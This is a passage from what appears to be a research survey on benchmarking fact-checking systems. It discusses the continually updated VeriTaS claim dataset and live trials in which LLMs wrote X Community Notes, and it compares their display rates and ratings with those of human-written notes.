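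VeriTaS is the closest thing to a ready supply of new claims. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 claims every quarter and have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. Fees for commercial models are only about $660 per quarter because the process is fully automatic. People checked the resulting labels on 204 claims and agreed with 97.5% of the labels. Claims from three quarters would be enough to detect a 3-point gap if *d* is 25%, and a trained detector could learn from the earlier quarters.

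If screening for old answers left only 17% of the claims, as in He and colleagues' collection, the twelve quarters from 2026 to 2028 would yield about 2,050 claims, slightly too few. Rothermel and colleagues could add more, because they have not processed all the fact-checks they collected.

VeriTaS suits prompted LLMs better than trained detectors. Many of its claims come with images or videos, which a text encoder cannot read. LLMs also produced some of its true claims by correcting false ones, and this extra rewriting may leave traces that a detector trained on thousands of examples might learn to use as a shortcut. Prompted models gained no consistent advantage from this, but Rothermel and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models still might. They tested only systems that rely on LLMs, including DEFAME and Loki, and no encoders.

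VeriTaS requires systems to ignore evidence published after the claim, but it scores only the verdict, so its results don't distinguish good searching from good judgement. AVeriTeC has shared evidence, but its claims are old. Lu and Setiawan write that no dataset yet combines claims from after the models' training with dated evidence, and that somebody will have to collect one. Such a dataset would need continual updating to stay current. XFacta, a collection of posts from X, was meant to be updated continuously, but He and colleagues report that the last update was in August 2025.

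### Trials on live posts

In a trial on a live platform, nobody can use later evidence because it does not exist yet. The largest such trials involve Community Notes, a programme on X in which users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to add AI note writers.

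Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used LLMs to write fact-checking notes on a platform for three months. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. They compared the 1,614 LLM notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. The platform showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the LLM notes. But the LLM could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the LLM notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

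The trial falls short of a fair test in other ways. The LLM chose which posts to write about. The raters were not blind, because X labels AI notes, and they rated helpfulness rather than accuracy. Among unfavourable ratings, "note not needed" was more common for the LLM's notes (37%, against 26% for human notes), often because the LLM had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

The Community Notes team at X describes a much larger system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The team stopped all updates for four weeks in June 2026 so that it could measure one fixed system. During those weeks, its AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone.

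This system uses small trained models as filters for LLMs. A simple neural network predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. In the largest feed, it sent only 17% of the 683,000 posts to the LLMs for research, but it also dropped about a quarter of the posts for which people had written a helpful note. After the LLMs draft notes, a fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, helps choose the best one. Once a note has at least three ratings, logistic regression estimates whether it is likely to fail and should be deleted.

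None of these trials included an earlier trained detector for comparison. Li and Bakker compared their LLM with human writers, and Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared the bots Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues compared their system with people and other AI writers, but did not control for cost.

Their system could support a closer comparison, because both DistilRoBERTa and a specially trained version of Grok predict whether raters will rate a note well, and the later ratings show which prediction was right. The paper does not report which model predicts better. Miller and colleagues plan a forum for comparing AI note writers directly, but a detector that returns only a label could not enter on its own because it cannot write a note.
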